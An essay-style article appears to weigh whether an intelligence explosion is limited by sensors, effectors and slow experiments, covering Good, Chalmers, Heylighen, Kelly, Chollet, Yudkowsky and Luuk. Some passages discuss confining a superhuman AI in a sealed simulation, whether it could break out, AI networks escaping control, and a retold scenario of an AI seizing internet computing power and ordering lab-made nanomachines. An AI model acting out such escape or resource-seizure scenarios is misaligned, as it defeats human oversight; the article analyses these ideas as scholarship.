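# Whether an intelligence explosion must wait for physical sensors and effectors

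## What an intelligence explosion is and how the objection from sensors and effectors runs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. It would be rapid because each generation of systems would build a more intelligent one. Writers disagree about whether it can happen and how long it would take. Some doubters hold that intelligence grows only with the flow of information between a system and its surroundings, and that this flow needs cameras, probes, robot arms and other equipment that takes decades to build. If they are right, a computer in a sealed building cannot reach superhuman intelligence in a year, however good its programs are.

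The pace matters because of the dangers. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists possible benefits of an explosion, including a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, and possible dangers, including an arms race of warring machines and the end of the human race. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that their institute's purpose is to prevent such a catastrophe. If the rise took thirty years, people would have time to notice a machine misbehaving, argue about the cause, change the law and try again, but a six-month rise might be over before a legislature had finished its hearings.

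### Good's machine and Chalmers's argument

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described the mechanism in 1959. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. After that, he expected medicine to make giant strides every month. He guessed the date would be 1978, and by "explosive" he meant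 far faster than any science had ever moved.

The version people quote came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before that proviso.) Good added that the machine would learn from experience, as a child does, only after its artificial neural network was adequately integrated with its "sensorium and motorium", its input and output. He did not ask whether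 the input and output would have to grow as the machine became more intelligent.

Chalmers recast Good's reasoning so that an opponent has to say which step is wrong. By AI he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

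- There will be AI before long (he calls this the equivalence premise).
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will in time be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. He supports the extension premise by observing that people can usually improve a method of making software. Sexual reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but he notes that doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies.

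The amplification premise restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor δ times as intelligent as itself, then after n generations intelligence is δⁿ times its starting level, and a hundredfold rise takes log 100 / log δ generations. With a gain of 10 per cent each time (δ = 1.1), that is 49 generations. If the gains shrink instead, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting level, and there is no explosion. Chalmers treats such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he suspects the opposite is true, because small differences in human design ability seem to produce very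 large differences in what people design.

That formula doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations take about four years if each lasts a month, and 49 years if each lasts a year. Chalmers gets his "soon after" by also assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain. Faster hardware shortens the time each cycle spends on thinking, but it does much less to shorten any time spent building a laboratory.

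Chalmers keeps his time scales deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he adds that "within years" would not be unreasonable and that some people would say days. He also qualifies all three premises with "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be motivational, as when people or machines decide against building a successor, or situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Chalmers insists that not everything that would stop an explosion counts as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be nearly trivial.

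### Sensors, effectors and bandwidth

A person catching a ball uses sensors, effectors and feedback. Her eyes are sensors because they turn the ball's position into nerve signals, and her arm and hand are effectors because they turn nerve signals into movement. As the ball approaches, she repeatedly moves her hand, sees how far it is from the ball's path, and corrects. In this process, called feedback, information about the result of one action guides the next.

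Now suppose the hall is lit only by a lamp that flashes once a second. A ball thrown across the hall is in the air for about that long, so she glimpses it once, perhaps twice. Her mind is as quick and her arm as strong as before, but she will drop most of her catches because she gets too little information to guide her movements. Bandwidth to the world is the rate, in bits per second, at which a system takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

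For an AI, a sensor is any device or person that turns a state of the world into information the AI receives, such as a satellite camera or a nurse who types in a patient's temperature. An effector is any device or person that turns the AI's output into a change in the world, such as a robot arm, a valve in a chemical plant or a technician following instructions on a screen. Sensors and effectors need not be in the same body as the computer. In 1962, Good imagined simple robots whose "brains" would be in large central machines, in constant communication with the bodies.

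### Situated and embodied cognition

The belief that bandwidth limits intelligence draws on a movement in cognitive science and philosophy. According to this movement, thinking depends on the body outside the brain, such as the structure of the sense organs ("embodied"), and on the environment in which the thinker acts ("situated" or "embedded"). The Philosopher's *artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction* groups these views with two related ones, the enactive and the extended, under the label "4E". The enactive view is that an organism perceives by acting. The extended view is that a tool such as a notebook can form part of a mind, and a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and Chalmers made it well known.

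The movement rejected symbolic AI, which was still strong in the 1980s and which its critics call "good old-fashioned AI". A symbolic program stores facts as strings of symbols and derives new ones by applying rules, much as a student manipulates equations. A medical program of that era might contain a rule linking fever and a stiff neck to meningitis, but a doctor had to examine the patient and type in the findings. The program linked the word "fever" only to other words, not to actual body heat. The critics thought this left out most of what intelligence is for. They held that even the ability to imagine complicated geometry grew out of a bodily grasp of orientation and gesture.

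*Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that embodiment is a continuing negotiation over the function, design and integrity of one's own body, rather than simply having a robot body. On this view, a program that cannot move through space might be more embodied than a machine that walks, and building many robots would not necessarily provide the embodiment that the theory calls for. The objection from sensors and effectors uses a simpler definition, a rich exchange of information and action with the physical world, which engineers can at least measure. Even on that definition, the case against symbolic AI shows at most that a mind needs some contact with the world. The objection also depends on a separate claim, that a better mind needs more contact.

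### The four premises

Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms, gave the fullest version of the objection in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Intelligence above the human level requires rich interaction with the physical world (the embodiment premise).
2. Each gain in intelligence requires a proportional gain in bandwidth to the world (the bandwidth premise).
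3. The extra bandwidth must come from sensors and effectors that do not yet exist (the new-hardware premise).
4. Those sensors and effectors take decades to build and integrate (the build-time premise).

Therefore machine intelligence cannot rise far beyond the human level in less than decades.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. Without the embodiment premise, a machine could use a simulated environment, which runs on chips and which anyone with more chips can copy. People who regard intelligence as computation, wherever the inputs come from, reject this premise. Chalmers does not need to reject it, because he replies that if a body matters, engineers can give the AI one.

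If instead a machine needs contact with the physical world but the need does not grow, as much contact as a human has might always be enough. Newton had roughly the same eyes and hands as his neighbours, but he used them differently. Defenders of a software-only explosion, in which better algorithms run on a roughly fixed stock of computer chips, have to deny the bandwidth premise, and most of their case consists of reasons to deny it.

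Different critics dispute the new-hardware premise. They point out that the world already contains billions of phones and cameras, many laboratories, and several billion people with good eyesight and working hands, and that a machine could reach all of these through a network. Heylighen thinks superhuman intelligence can emerge only as a "Global Brain", a self-organising network of humans, computers and other technologies. This puts him in an odd position, because much of such a network already exists.

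People who expect an industrial explosion reject the remaining premise, about build time. They argue that once AI and robots can do the work of making more robots and factories, physical production will speed up too. Even if they are right, a related objection would still stand. Some experiments can't be sped up by more instruments or a cleverer experimenter, and this limit doesn't depend on how long it takes to build a sensor.

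### No explosion, or a slow one

Chalmers asks his opponents to say exactly where his argument fails, and the shortage of sensors could be treated as any of three problems. First, a machine with too little contact with the world may lack the ability to design a better successor, in which case the proportionality thesis is false. Second, it may keep writing better programs without getting better at biology, so that one ability explodes but the ones people care about do not. Third, it may have the ability but lack the parts. Chalmers counts such a shortage of resources as a situational defeater, though he admits in a footnote that the line between a blocked capacity and a missing one is blurry. If the shortage is a defeater, his conclusion stands, because he claims only that AI++ will come absent defeaters, but that conclusion gives no guidance about whether or when AI++ will come.

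Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two conclusions. One is that there will be no explosion, because the gains from each cycle of the loop shrink and intelligence levels off not far above the human level. The other is that the loop works but the explosion takes decades, because each cycle includes time for construction. The four premises support only the second conclusion, since a machine that had waited thirty years for its instruments could still use them once they arrived.

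A slow explosion is also compatible with what Chalmers wrote. He allows decades for each step after human-level AI, and in his later reply to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*, he adds "another century for embodiment and environmental interactions" to his estimate of how long it would take to emulate a human mind. The four premises do conflict with forecasts that the last steps will take months or days. They may also conflict with Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who define an explosion as a chain of events leading "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole, depending on what counts as fairly rapid.

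To get from "slow" to "never", a sceptic needs another premise, such as that returns diminish or that the stock of equipment cannot keep growing. Even without one, the rate of growth matters a great deal. If the bandwidth premise is true, a hundredfold gain in intelligence needs a hundredfold gain in bandwidth. If bandwidth also rises in step with the stock of sensors and effectors, and that stock grows by 3 per cent a year, the gain takes about 156 years, which hardly anyone would call an explosion. It takes 33 years if the stock doubles every five years, and a little over three if it doubles every six months, though in that last case the build-time premise is false.

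## Heylighen's argument from embodied intelligence, and Chalmers's reply

Besides making a prediction, Chalmers's article proposed that, for safety, people first create superhuman machines inside a simulated world, with no means of acting outside it, and watch how they behave. He called this a leakproof singularity ("singularity" is another name for an intelligence explosion). Heylighen wrote his paper for a journal symposium on the article and focused on these sealed machines. As his title implies, he thought they would never become intelligent enough to get out.

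### A brain in a vat

Heylighen's argument in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* starts from the view that intelligence is continuous coordination between an agent and its environment, which depends on a dense two-way flow of perception and movement. Someone making caramel, for example, watches the sugar darken, smells it, tilts the pan and takes it off the heat a few seconds before it burns. The recipe may just say "cook until amber", which helps a person who has a stove, eyes and some memory of burnt sugar. On Heylighen's view, the intelligence lies in the cook's whole interaction with the pan, and the recipe records very little of it.

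In the "brain in a vat" thought experiment, a brain floats in a tank while a computer supplies all its sensations. Heylighen applies the phrase to an AI that has plenty of computing power but no real surroundings. A simulated world would only partly solve the problem, because sugar burns in a simulated kitchen only if a programmer has included the chemistry of sugar. Simulations sometimes surprise the people who write them, since known laws can have consequences that nobody has worked out. But if the programmer has the chemistry wrong, the AI will learn it wrong, and nothing inside the simulation will correct the mistake.

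Heylighen then turns to the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in the history of AI. Computers could reason quickly from facts, but someone had to supply the facts, and that was slow. His first example is Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its staff wrote down common sense by hand as logical statements, but when Heylighen's paper appeared 28 years later, the program still lacked the common sense of a child. His second example is Watson, an IBM system that beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson searched millions of pages of existing text instead of relying on facts entered by hand. It could not hear the other contestants, and it once repeated a wrong answer that a rival had just given.

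This part of the paper has aged worst. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting missing or following words in billions of texts that people have written, so nobody has to type in common sense one fact at a time. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, grants that these programs show "remarkable intelligence" and can draw on far more knowledge than any one person has. His explanation keeps much of his older view. Over millennia, billions of people acted on the world, noticed what happened and wrote down the regularities, which LLMs then learned without repeating the work. He expects further training on this material to bring smaller and smaller gains, since LLMs have now absorbed most of it. On this account, the slow step is now finding out things that no human has yet written down.

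That seems a reasonable repair, but it gives up Heylighen's 2012 claim that intelligence could not even arise without a high-bandwidth exchange of perception and movement. A program that learned from text to discuss almost any subject like a well-read expert has had no such exchange of its own. Other people's experience, acquired second-hand, was evidently enough for that ability. Whether it is enough for everything people mean by intelligence is a separate dispute.

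Heylighen next argues that engineers would find it very hard to give the AI a body. Evolution took billions of years to produce human senses and muscles, and engineers would have to build devices that match them. To build something like a hand, they would need materials science, mechanics, electronics, control theory and a good deal of neuroscience. Because the work must integrate so many disciplines, Heylighen expects it to go slowly.

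The time evolution took to produce the eye is a poor guide to how long engineers need to build a camera. Engineers took about 150 years to get from the first photographs in the 1820s to a digital camera in 1975. That is vastly faster than evolution but much slower than an intelligence explosion would be, so the comparison does little to settle whether an explosion must wait for physical sensors.

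Heylighen's point about integration is harder to answer. If touch-sensitive skin makes a robot hand heavier, the hand needs stronger motors, which give off more heat, and the program that controls the grip needs retraining. Some of the delay in such work comes from specialists explaining themselves to each other, and an AI that was expert in every field would remove it. The rest comes from making parts and testing them. If a ten-year project consists of seven years of thinking and meetings and three of making and testing, an infinitely fast designer would still need three years, or seven if the proportions were reversed. How much integration would slow an intelligence explosion depends on those proportions, which surely differ a lot between a camera chip and an artificial hand.

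### Why closed self-improvement might level off

Heylighen also argues that a system that works only on itself will tend to converge, with each round of improvement smaller than the last, until it settles near a limit. This argument doesn't depend on how hard robots are to build.

He uses square roots to show that feeding an output back in as the next input doesn't by itself produce explosive growth. Starting from 100, repeatedly pressing a calculator's square-root key gives 10, then about 3.16, then about 1.78, with the results approaching 1.

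That much is right, and it is a useful warning against assuming that recursion guarantees runaway growth. But the result depends on which key is pressed. Pressing the squaring key repeatedly, starting from 1.1, gives 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59, 21.1 and then about 446. Both operations leave the number 1 unchanged, but near 1 the square root roughly halves the remaining distance at each step, while squaring roughly doubles it. In general, if each generation's ability is some function *f* of the previous generation's, ability settles near a fixed point (a value that *f* leaves unchanged) when the slope of *f* there is between −1 and 1, and it moves away when the slope is greater than 1. The example shows that a loop can converge, but not which kind of function describes machines that design machines.

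Heylighen's other illustration is closer to the subject. A supercompiler is a program that rewrites other programs to run more efficiently, and engineers can apply it to its own code. In his example, the first pass doubles its speed, the second multiplies it by 1.3 and the third by 1.1, making it 2.86 times as fast as at the start. If each further gain is about a third of the one before, its speed never gets much above three times the original.

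This example is weak because a faster supercompiler only makes the same kinds of change to a program in less time, so there is little reason to expect a second pass to find much that the first one missed. A machine that does AI research might invent a method its predecessor didn't have, which the next round could then use. Chalmers makes roughly this reply to Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who also contributed to the symposium. He expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, rather than any single method to lead from human-level AI to AI++. He contrasts this "hill-leaping" with the step-by-step climbing that ordinary refinement allows.

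Chalmers acknowledges that little has been proved here. He reports that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered him a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher could teach people to be even better teachers than herself, they could do the same for their pupils, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects to happen. Chalmers thinks the proportionality thesis arguably fails for teaching even in ordinary cases, and that the capacity of the brain may limit the gains in extraordinary ones. A defender can say that machine design is different because designers can change the capacity of the machine itself. That answer is plausible, but it is a further claim about machines that doesn't follow from the structure of Good's argument alone.

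Part of Heylighen's 2012 explanation for why a closed system would converge concerned values, by which he means systematic preferences, or criteria for judging one option better than another. A machine that rewrites itself needs such criteria to tell improvements from changes for the worse. Heylighen thought that values need a rich environment, so a sealed machine would lack them and its explosion would slow down. Chalmers calls the point intriguing but replies that it is no worry for an AI that has a rich environment.

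Heylighen's later work explains more clearly why values matter for problem-solving. By his rough count, a chess player who has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. No computer can examine them all, so the player needs some sense of which are worth examining. Heylighen argues that living things get this sense from their values, which direct their attention to what bears on survival. AI researchers call the difficulty of managing without such a filter the frame problem.

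Heylighen then weakens his 2012 argument by claiming that LLMs get around the frame problem because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from the same texts. He insists that these values are only "acquired preferences", without the force of an organism's need to stay alive. But acquired preferences may be enough to tell a promising line of research from a silly one, at least where people have written about similar cases. So a shortage of values no longer seems likely to do much to slow systems that have learned from human writing.

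What remains is the argument from data, and it's the better one. However long a system works on itself, Heylighen writes in 2026, it cannot gain a much broader understanding of the world than its stored data allow. He compares this with human reflection, which helps people correct mistakes and see deeper into what they already know, but can't tell them how an untried experiment will turn out. He also points to computational reflection, a line of work from the 1980s on programs that could examine their own reasoning, which he says led to no spectacular advances. (That history is weak evidence, since those programs were far less capable than present ones.)

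Heylighen also says that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems, such as proving theorems, writing code or playing chess, but helps much less with societies, markets or the weather, where chance and missing information limit what anyone can predict. His opponents can use this distinction, because much of AI design consists of mathematics and code. If that work is mostly well-structured, a closed system could become far better at designing AI systems while learning nothing new about markets or the weather. Heylighen would reply that this isn't real-world intelligence, but that may not reassure someone worried about dangerous machines.

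### The Global Brain

Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to come from the Global Brain, the network of people and machines, and not from any single AI. He calls this network a nervous system for the planet. The idea is older than the internet, and in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* Heylighen traces it through authors including Herbert Spencer, H. G. Wells and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

The mechanism resembles learning in a neural network, with people and devices in place of neurons. Heylighen describes a mathematical model of it in *The Global Brain*, the summary of a talk. "Challenges", meaning problems, questions or opportunities, travel along links between agents, which may be people or machines. When an agent benefits from a challenge that arrived along a link, the link becomes stronger, so similar challenges are more likely to take that route again. For example, a doctor sends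 a puzzling X-ray to three colleagues, one of them recognises the disease, and next time the doctor asks that colleague first. Unproductive links fade, and over many exchanges the network gets better at sending each problem to a person or machine that can solve it.

A network like this avoids the difficulties Heylighen sees in a sealed AI. Its members already have eyes and hands, and they care how things turn out. It also takes in new information constantly, so his argument about closed systems doesn't apply.

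Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, expects a global intelligence to acquire practical versions of four divine attributes. It would know everything needed to solve people's problems, be available anywhere at any time, supply any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. He also sees dangers, including failures that cascade through an overconnected network and a backlash against changes that come too fast, and he proposes a "global immune system" against the worst of them.

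It is hard to see how strengthening useful links alone would produce benevolence, or products at negligible cost. The model describes how problems reach those who can solve them, but it doesn't explain how a factory comes to exist, or why a network of people with conflicting interests would aim at everybody's happiness. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) shares the basic idea but is far more worried than Heylighen. She argues that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network that includes LLMs, and fears that AI services from different companies could organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that the usual methods of controlling a single AI wouldn't work on.

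### How much Heylighen claimed

The four-premise objection is a reconstruction, and it goes further than Heylighen did. He ties intelligence to high-bandwidth interaction, but he doesn't claim that each gain in intelligence needs a proportional gain in bandwidth, or that the necessary sensors and effectors will take decades to build. In the preprint of *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, he writes "for the foreseeable future", which could mean ten years or a hundred. In 2026 he bases his argument on diminishing returns and the need for new data.

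Heylighen does write of "decades", but in predicting when the Global Brain will arrive. In 2013 he thought that its four attributes would probably become real "within the next few decades", and he gave the same rough period in the summary of his talk. His earlier page (1997) is bolder, claiming that intelligence, information and innovation don't face the limits to growth that finite resources impose. He thought several trends were accelerating towards a point in the first half of the twenty-first century, after which a wholly new kind of development would begin.

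One can reconcile that page with the convergence argument of 2012 by saying that open systems can grow without limit and closed ones can't. But Heylighen is hard to cite in support of the claim that superhuman intelligence must come slowly, because his own forecast was about as early as those of many people who expect it from AI. He disagreed with Chalmers mainly about where superhuman intelligence would appear and how much of it would consist of people.

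The stronger premises are still worth keeping, because an argument about speed needs numbers and Heylighen's text contains almost none. His thesis about the nature of mind becomes a forecast only with both the bandwidth and build-time premises, and the evidence for them has to come from other sources.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers replied to all 26 commentaries in the symposium. He counted Heylighen among seven wholehearted sceptics, and said that four of them, including Heylighen, had expressed their doubts without really engaging his argument. That last judgement is a little harsh. Chalmers also regretted that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis. Heylighen's examples of loops that converge bear directly on that thesis, although he didn't present them as an attack on a numbered premise.

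Chalmers replies that his argument does not require equating intelligence with information-processing. If a body is crucial to intelligence, engineers can build one, and the argument then applies to an AI that has a robot body and lives among other intelligent systems. Alternatively, people could emulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. Chalmers accepts that this may take more resources than emulating the brain alone, but he thinks the rest of the reasoning is unaffected.

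Chalmers's reply successfully defends his conclusion. He argued that AI++ will come within centuries unless something prevents it, and a need for bodies doesn't show that it won't. Muehlhauser and Salamon take a similar view. They don't assume that early AIs will be local or easily "disembodied", so they don't count objections to that assumption as objections to AI or an intelligence explosion.

The reply gives much less support to the claim that the rise would be fast. A robot with a real body gets correct information about the world, but only as fast as events happen. A cup takes as long to fall for a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human one. In his original article Chalmers relied on fast hardware to make each step come "soon after" the last, and a machine that must learn by handling things gives up part of that advantage. A thousand robots could pool what they learn, but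 someone would have to build them. A simulated body can run as fast as the chips allow, but it teaches only what follows from the laws and facts that people put into the simulation, which was Heylighen's complaint about the vat. Simulation may be excellent practice for walking across a room, but it is a doubtful way to find out whether a new drug damages the liver, because the simulation would lack the facts about the liver that the drug's makers need to learn.

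Chalmers's further century for embodiment is also less relevant to Heylighen's argument than it might seem. He offers it in reply to another critic, Arkady Plotnitsky, who had argued that the brain may be too complex to emulate. Chalmers thinks people will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows a second century for any remaining structure and a third for the body and its environment, which puts human-level AI around the year 2300 on what he calls conservative assumptions.

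All of that time passes before the first human-level AI exists, so we can't infer from it whether AI+ and AI++ would need better senses and instruments of their own. If a single set of equipment is enough, the century's delay is not repeated and the explosion could still be quick once it began. But the delays would add up if every generation needed new equipment. In the earlier example, a hundredfold rise in steps of 10 per cent took 49 generations. With five years of construction for each, the rise would last 245 years, and Chalmers's premise that AI++ follows AI+ within decades would fail too.

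Chalmers argues that speed alone could produce something close to AI++, even if better algorithms ran out. He imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. But a lot of those years went into building reactors and uranium plants, and some of the physics had to wait for them. It was not until 1944, after a reactor at Oak Ridge had produced enough plutonium to measure, that physicists confirmed the reactor-made metal would not work in the gun-type bomb they had planned. A being that could do all the project's calculations in a second would still have had to wait for the plutonium. Chalmers can stipulate a being that gets round this, but then he is assuming the physical capacity that Heylighen says such a being lacks.

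### From a sealed machine to a connected one

Heylighen's argument is strongest against the AI he was targeting, one sealed inside a simulation. Such an AI can't check its beliefs against anything outside the simulation, and at some point that must limit what it knows. But Chalmers proposed sealing the AI only as a precaution. In his reply, he says that someone will probably produce an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, whatever careful people do, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

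An AI with an internet connection is not a closed system in Heylighen's sense, because it can read this morning's measurements from a weather station, run a program and see whether it crashes, or ask a chemist what colour the solution turned. The convergence argument as it stands therefore doesn't apply to it. A weaker claim does apply, namely that its knowledge of the world can't grow faster than its supply of new observations for long. This claim implies a slow explosion only if that supply grows slowly and the machine can't get much more out of the observations it already has.

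The difficulty of building artificial eyes and hands also matters less here, because people already have eyes and hands. Heylighen's Global Brain depends on this, and critics can use it against him. His 2026 wording seems to leave room for their objection. He says that no *independent* AI system can gather the data it needs, and that the job is best done by people with the help of AI, sensors, robots, satellites, microscopes and telescopes. An AI that sends instructions to a thousand laboratories isn't independent in this sense, but it may still do most of the network's thinking.

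Other parts of his case carry over better. Heylighen points out that developers freeze an LLM's internal settings after training, so the model doesn't learn from its conversations. It can use what a user told it earlier in the same exchange, but that doesn't change how it answers anyone else. A model can therefore be connected to the world without learning from it. Developers can collect the results and train the next model on them, so the information is learned after a delay. How short that delay can be depends on software and computing costs, and has little to do with robot hands.

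The other part of Heylighen's argument that survives concerns information that nobody has recorded. He says neural networks might discover molecular causes of cancer that people have missed, if they have good data. But he argues that no system, however intelligent, can predict which individual will commit which crime at which moment, because reliable data on people's moment-to-moment feelings and circumstances don't exist. An internet connection gives an AI access to existing measurements and lets it request new ones, but doesn't make the results arrive any sooner. If an AI asks a laboratory whether a compound stops a certain tumour from growing, someone has to add the compound to living cells and wait, and many human cancer cells take about a day to divide.

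## The case that knowledge grows only as fast as experiments

Physical tests take time, which limits how fast an AI can learn, however clever it is. If an AI is waiting for cells to divide, a better sensor won't make them divide sooner. An argument from this experimental bottleneck doesn't depend on the bandwidth premise or the new-hardware premise, so it could hold even if robots became cheap and plentiful. It does require an estimate of how long the tests take and how many must happen one after another.

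### Kelly on "thinkism"

In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium, and used the title as a name for the belief he was attacking. The essay repeats a story that he attributes to believers in the singularity. In the story, a machine more intelligent than any human takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and then works out how proteins fold. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories that make peptides, which are short chains of the building blocks of proteins. The peptides arrive two days later and, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones.

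Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appears. He thinks the story confuses intelligence with work, and "thinkism" is his word for the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back. Nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading every paper on ageing and then reflecting, because the papers don't contain enough data. The data have to come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. He adds that physicists a thousand times as intelligent as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. (The collider is really an example of slow construction. The ageing cell is the better example here, since the wait would remain even in a fully equipped laboratory.)

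In a longer 2017 essay, Kelly argued that simulations would not remove the need for experiments. In his view, a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and people must check it against the real subject, which moves at its own pace. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

That is probably true of complete simulations, but scientists rarely need them. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that leave out nearly everything about the Moon except its size and orbit. They can because they know which details don't matter, but biologists mostly don't know that yet about the human body.

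Part of the story has come true since Kelly wrote. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Computation therefore got much more out of old data than one would expect from Kelly's remarks about reading and reflecting. But the program had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, and its success did not lead to self-assembling machines being delivered by mail.

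Kelly's claim is weaker than his term for it suggests. He says that AI will significantly speed up discovery, partly by asking questions no human would ask. He denies only that discoveries will arrive within the first minute, hour, day or year. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine in ten years could agree with nearly all of that.

### Hawkins, Chollet and Yudkowsky

Jeff Hawkins, chief scientist at the research company Numenta, draws a similar conclusion from his work on the brain. His book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) has a chapter on the existential risks of machine intelligence. According to Shortform, a website that summarises books, he doubts that AIs which build better AIs would leave humanity behind, because an AI gains knowledge by running experiments and gathering data. The physical world would therefore limit what it can do and how fast it can learn, no matter how intelligent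 it became.

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a person's surroundings, not the brain, currently limit what the person can do. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole production line to turn out more goods. In an interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he said that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment together, and that whenever one part of such a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. He thinks many people alive today may have gifts like Einstein's but never show them, because they never meet the right problem at the right time.

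In Chollet's version, the scarce resource is the opportunity to use one's intelligence, and slow experiments would be only one reason for that. His example of Einstein doesn't entirely support his argument. Einstein could develop special relativity, published in 1905 while he was still a patent clerk, without a laboratory because other people had already done experiments that he could think about.

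Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the intelligence explosion, answered Chollet almost paragraph by paragraph in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepts that any learner needs some experience to get from broad starting assumptions to a specific problem, but he rejects the conclusion that it needs a large amount. An AI might need three days of experience where Chollet's readers imagine three decades. Yudkowsky also points out that people depend on their bodies and surroundings as much as chimpanzees do, yet have become far more capable.

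The objection works against Chollet, who gives no quantities, but Yudkowsky gives none for physical experiments either. He relies heavily on AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human players of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. The rules of Go fix the consequences of every move, so a computer can play millions of games without any data from the outside world. Nobody has comparable rules for how the liver works. Yudkowsky suggests that human civilisation also learned by "a certain sort of self-play", which may be true, but farmers could learn from only one or two harvests a year.

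In one thought experiment, Yudkowsky imagines that AI researchers' brains run a thousand times faster, and that they have computers but can do no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that AI progress might then speed up only fiftyfold. If the researchers kept working in the same way, that figure would imply that everything besides thinking had taken up just 2 per cent of their time before the speedup. If it had taken up 10 per cent, the gain would be less than tenfold. But Yudkowsky expects them to change how they work, choosing less ambitious experiments that finish sooner. That possibility matters more than his guess, because the time an experiment takes would then depend partly on who designs it.

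Chollet also argues from history that science has improved itself for centuries and has still progressed at a roughly constant rate. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent decades but blames human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect to hamper a single AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak sympathises with parts of Chollet's essay but thinks that science has been accelerating, because scientists keep using its results to make better tools. This history is weak evidence about AI, because the number of scientists grew over the same period and there is no agreed measure of how much they discovered.

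### Luuk's model

Hendrik Luuk (2026) models the bottleneck mathematically in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He starts with a narrow definition of intelligence, which compares two systems that have access to the same knowledge and the same computing budget. Each system produces a ranked list of hypotheses, and experimenters test them all. A system's score is the share of its hypotheses that pass, with extra weight for those near the top of its list. The more intelligent system is the one with the higher average score over many such tasks.

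Luuk defines knowledge as the set of hypotheses that have passed a test. By this definition, reasoning alone can produce beliefs worth testing but can't add to knowledge of the physical world. He cites the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. He also argues that Archimedes had the intelligence to discover relativity but lacked centuries of other people's observations and mathematics.

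People often act on beliefs that haven't passed such a test, though. The physicists at Los Alamos never set off a complete uranium bomb before an American crew dropped one on Hiroshima, because they trusted the simple gun design. They did test the more complicated plutonium bomb before it was used. The uranium bomb shows that a capable designer can sometimes skip the last and slowest test. It doesn't show that thought can replace experiment, because the physicists' trust in the design rested on years of measurements.

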